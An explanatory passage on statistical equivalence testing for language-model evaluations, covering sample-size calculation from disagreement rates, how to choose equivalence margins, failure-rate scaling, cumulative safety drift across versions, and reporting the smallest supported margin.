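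When two language models answer the same prompts, the sample-size formula uses the share of prompts on which they disagree instead of the variance between runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* describes two compressed models that scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. It calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. That many questions gives about 60% power, because equivalence requires passing two tests and the formula allows for a missed result in only one. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula that splits this allowance between the two tests, which raises the number to about 3,800.

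The same data can show a statistically significant difference and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) found significant differences between four models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within an equivalence margin of 10 points.

Almost any result can pass as "no worse" if the margin is wide enough, so researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data. *PRISM* (2026) used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known, and properly labelled the analysis exploratory. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement or a known noise level. For safety, the practical requirement is the better basis, because a margin based on noise lets a more erratic method pass with a larger increase in harm. *Decision Models for Multilingual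 Emotion Classification* (2026) set a margin of 0.02 before comparing it with the spread across three seeds, which was about the same size.

The margin must also suit the failure rate. A margin of five percentage points may be tolerable when violations occur in 30% of episodes, but if the old method fails in 1%, it would let the rate rise to 6%. Showing that a 1% failure rate has not risen by more than half a point takes about 4,900 independent episodes per arm.

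Safety can decline slowly even if every new version passes its test. If each version may be up to 5 points worse than the last, four versions could add 20 points of harm. Comparing every version with the same original baseline prevents this. A poor judge is another risk, because random labelling errors pull both methods' measured rates together and make equivalence easier to show.

Readers may also disagree with the chosen margin. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* therefore reports the smallest margin that each comparison would support, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does the same instead of giving a verdict. Readers can find this margin from the confidence interval. Dunn and colleagues describe an HIV trial with a margin of 12 points, in which the interval showed that the new treatment was at most 4.7 points worse. They argue that 4.7 is the more useful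 result because the 12 was arbitrary.
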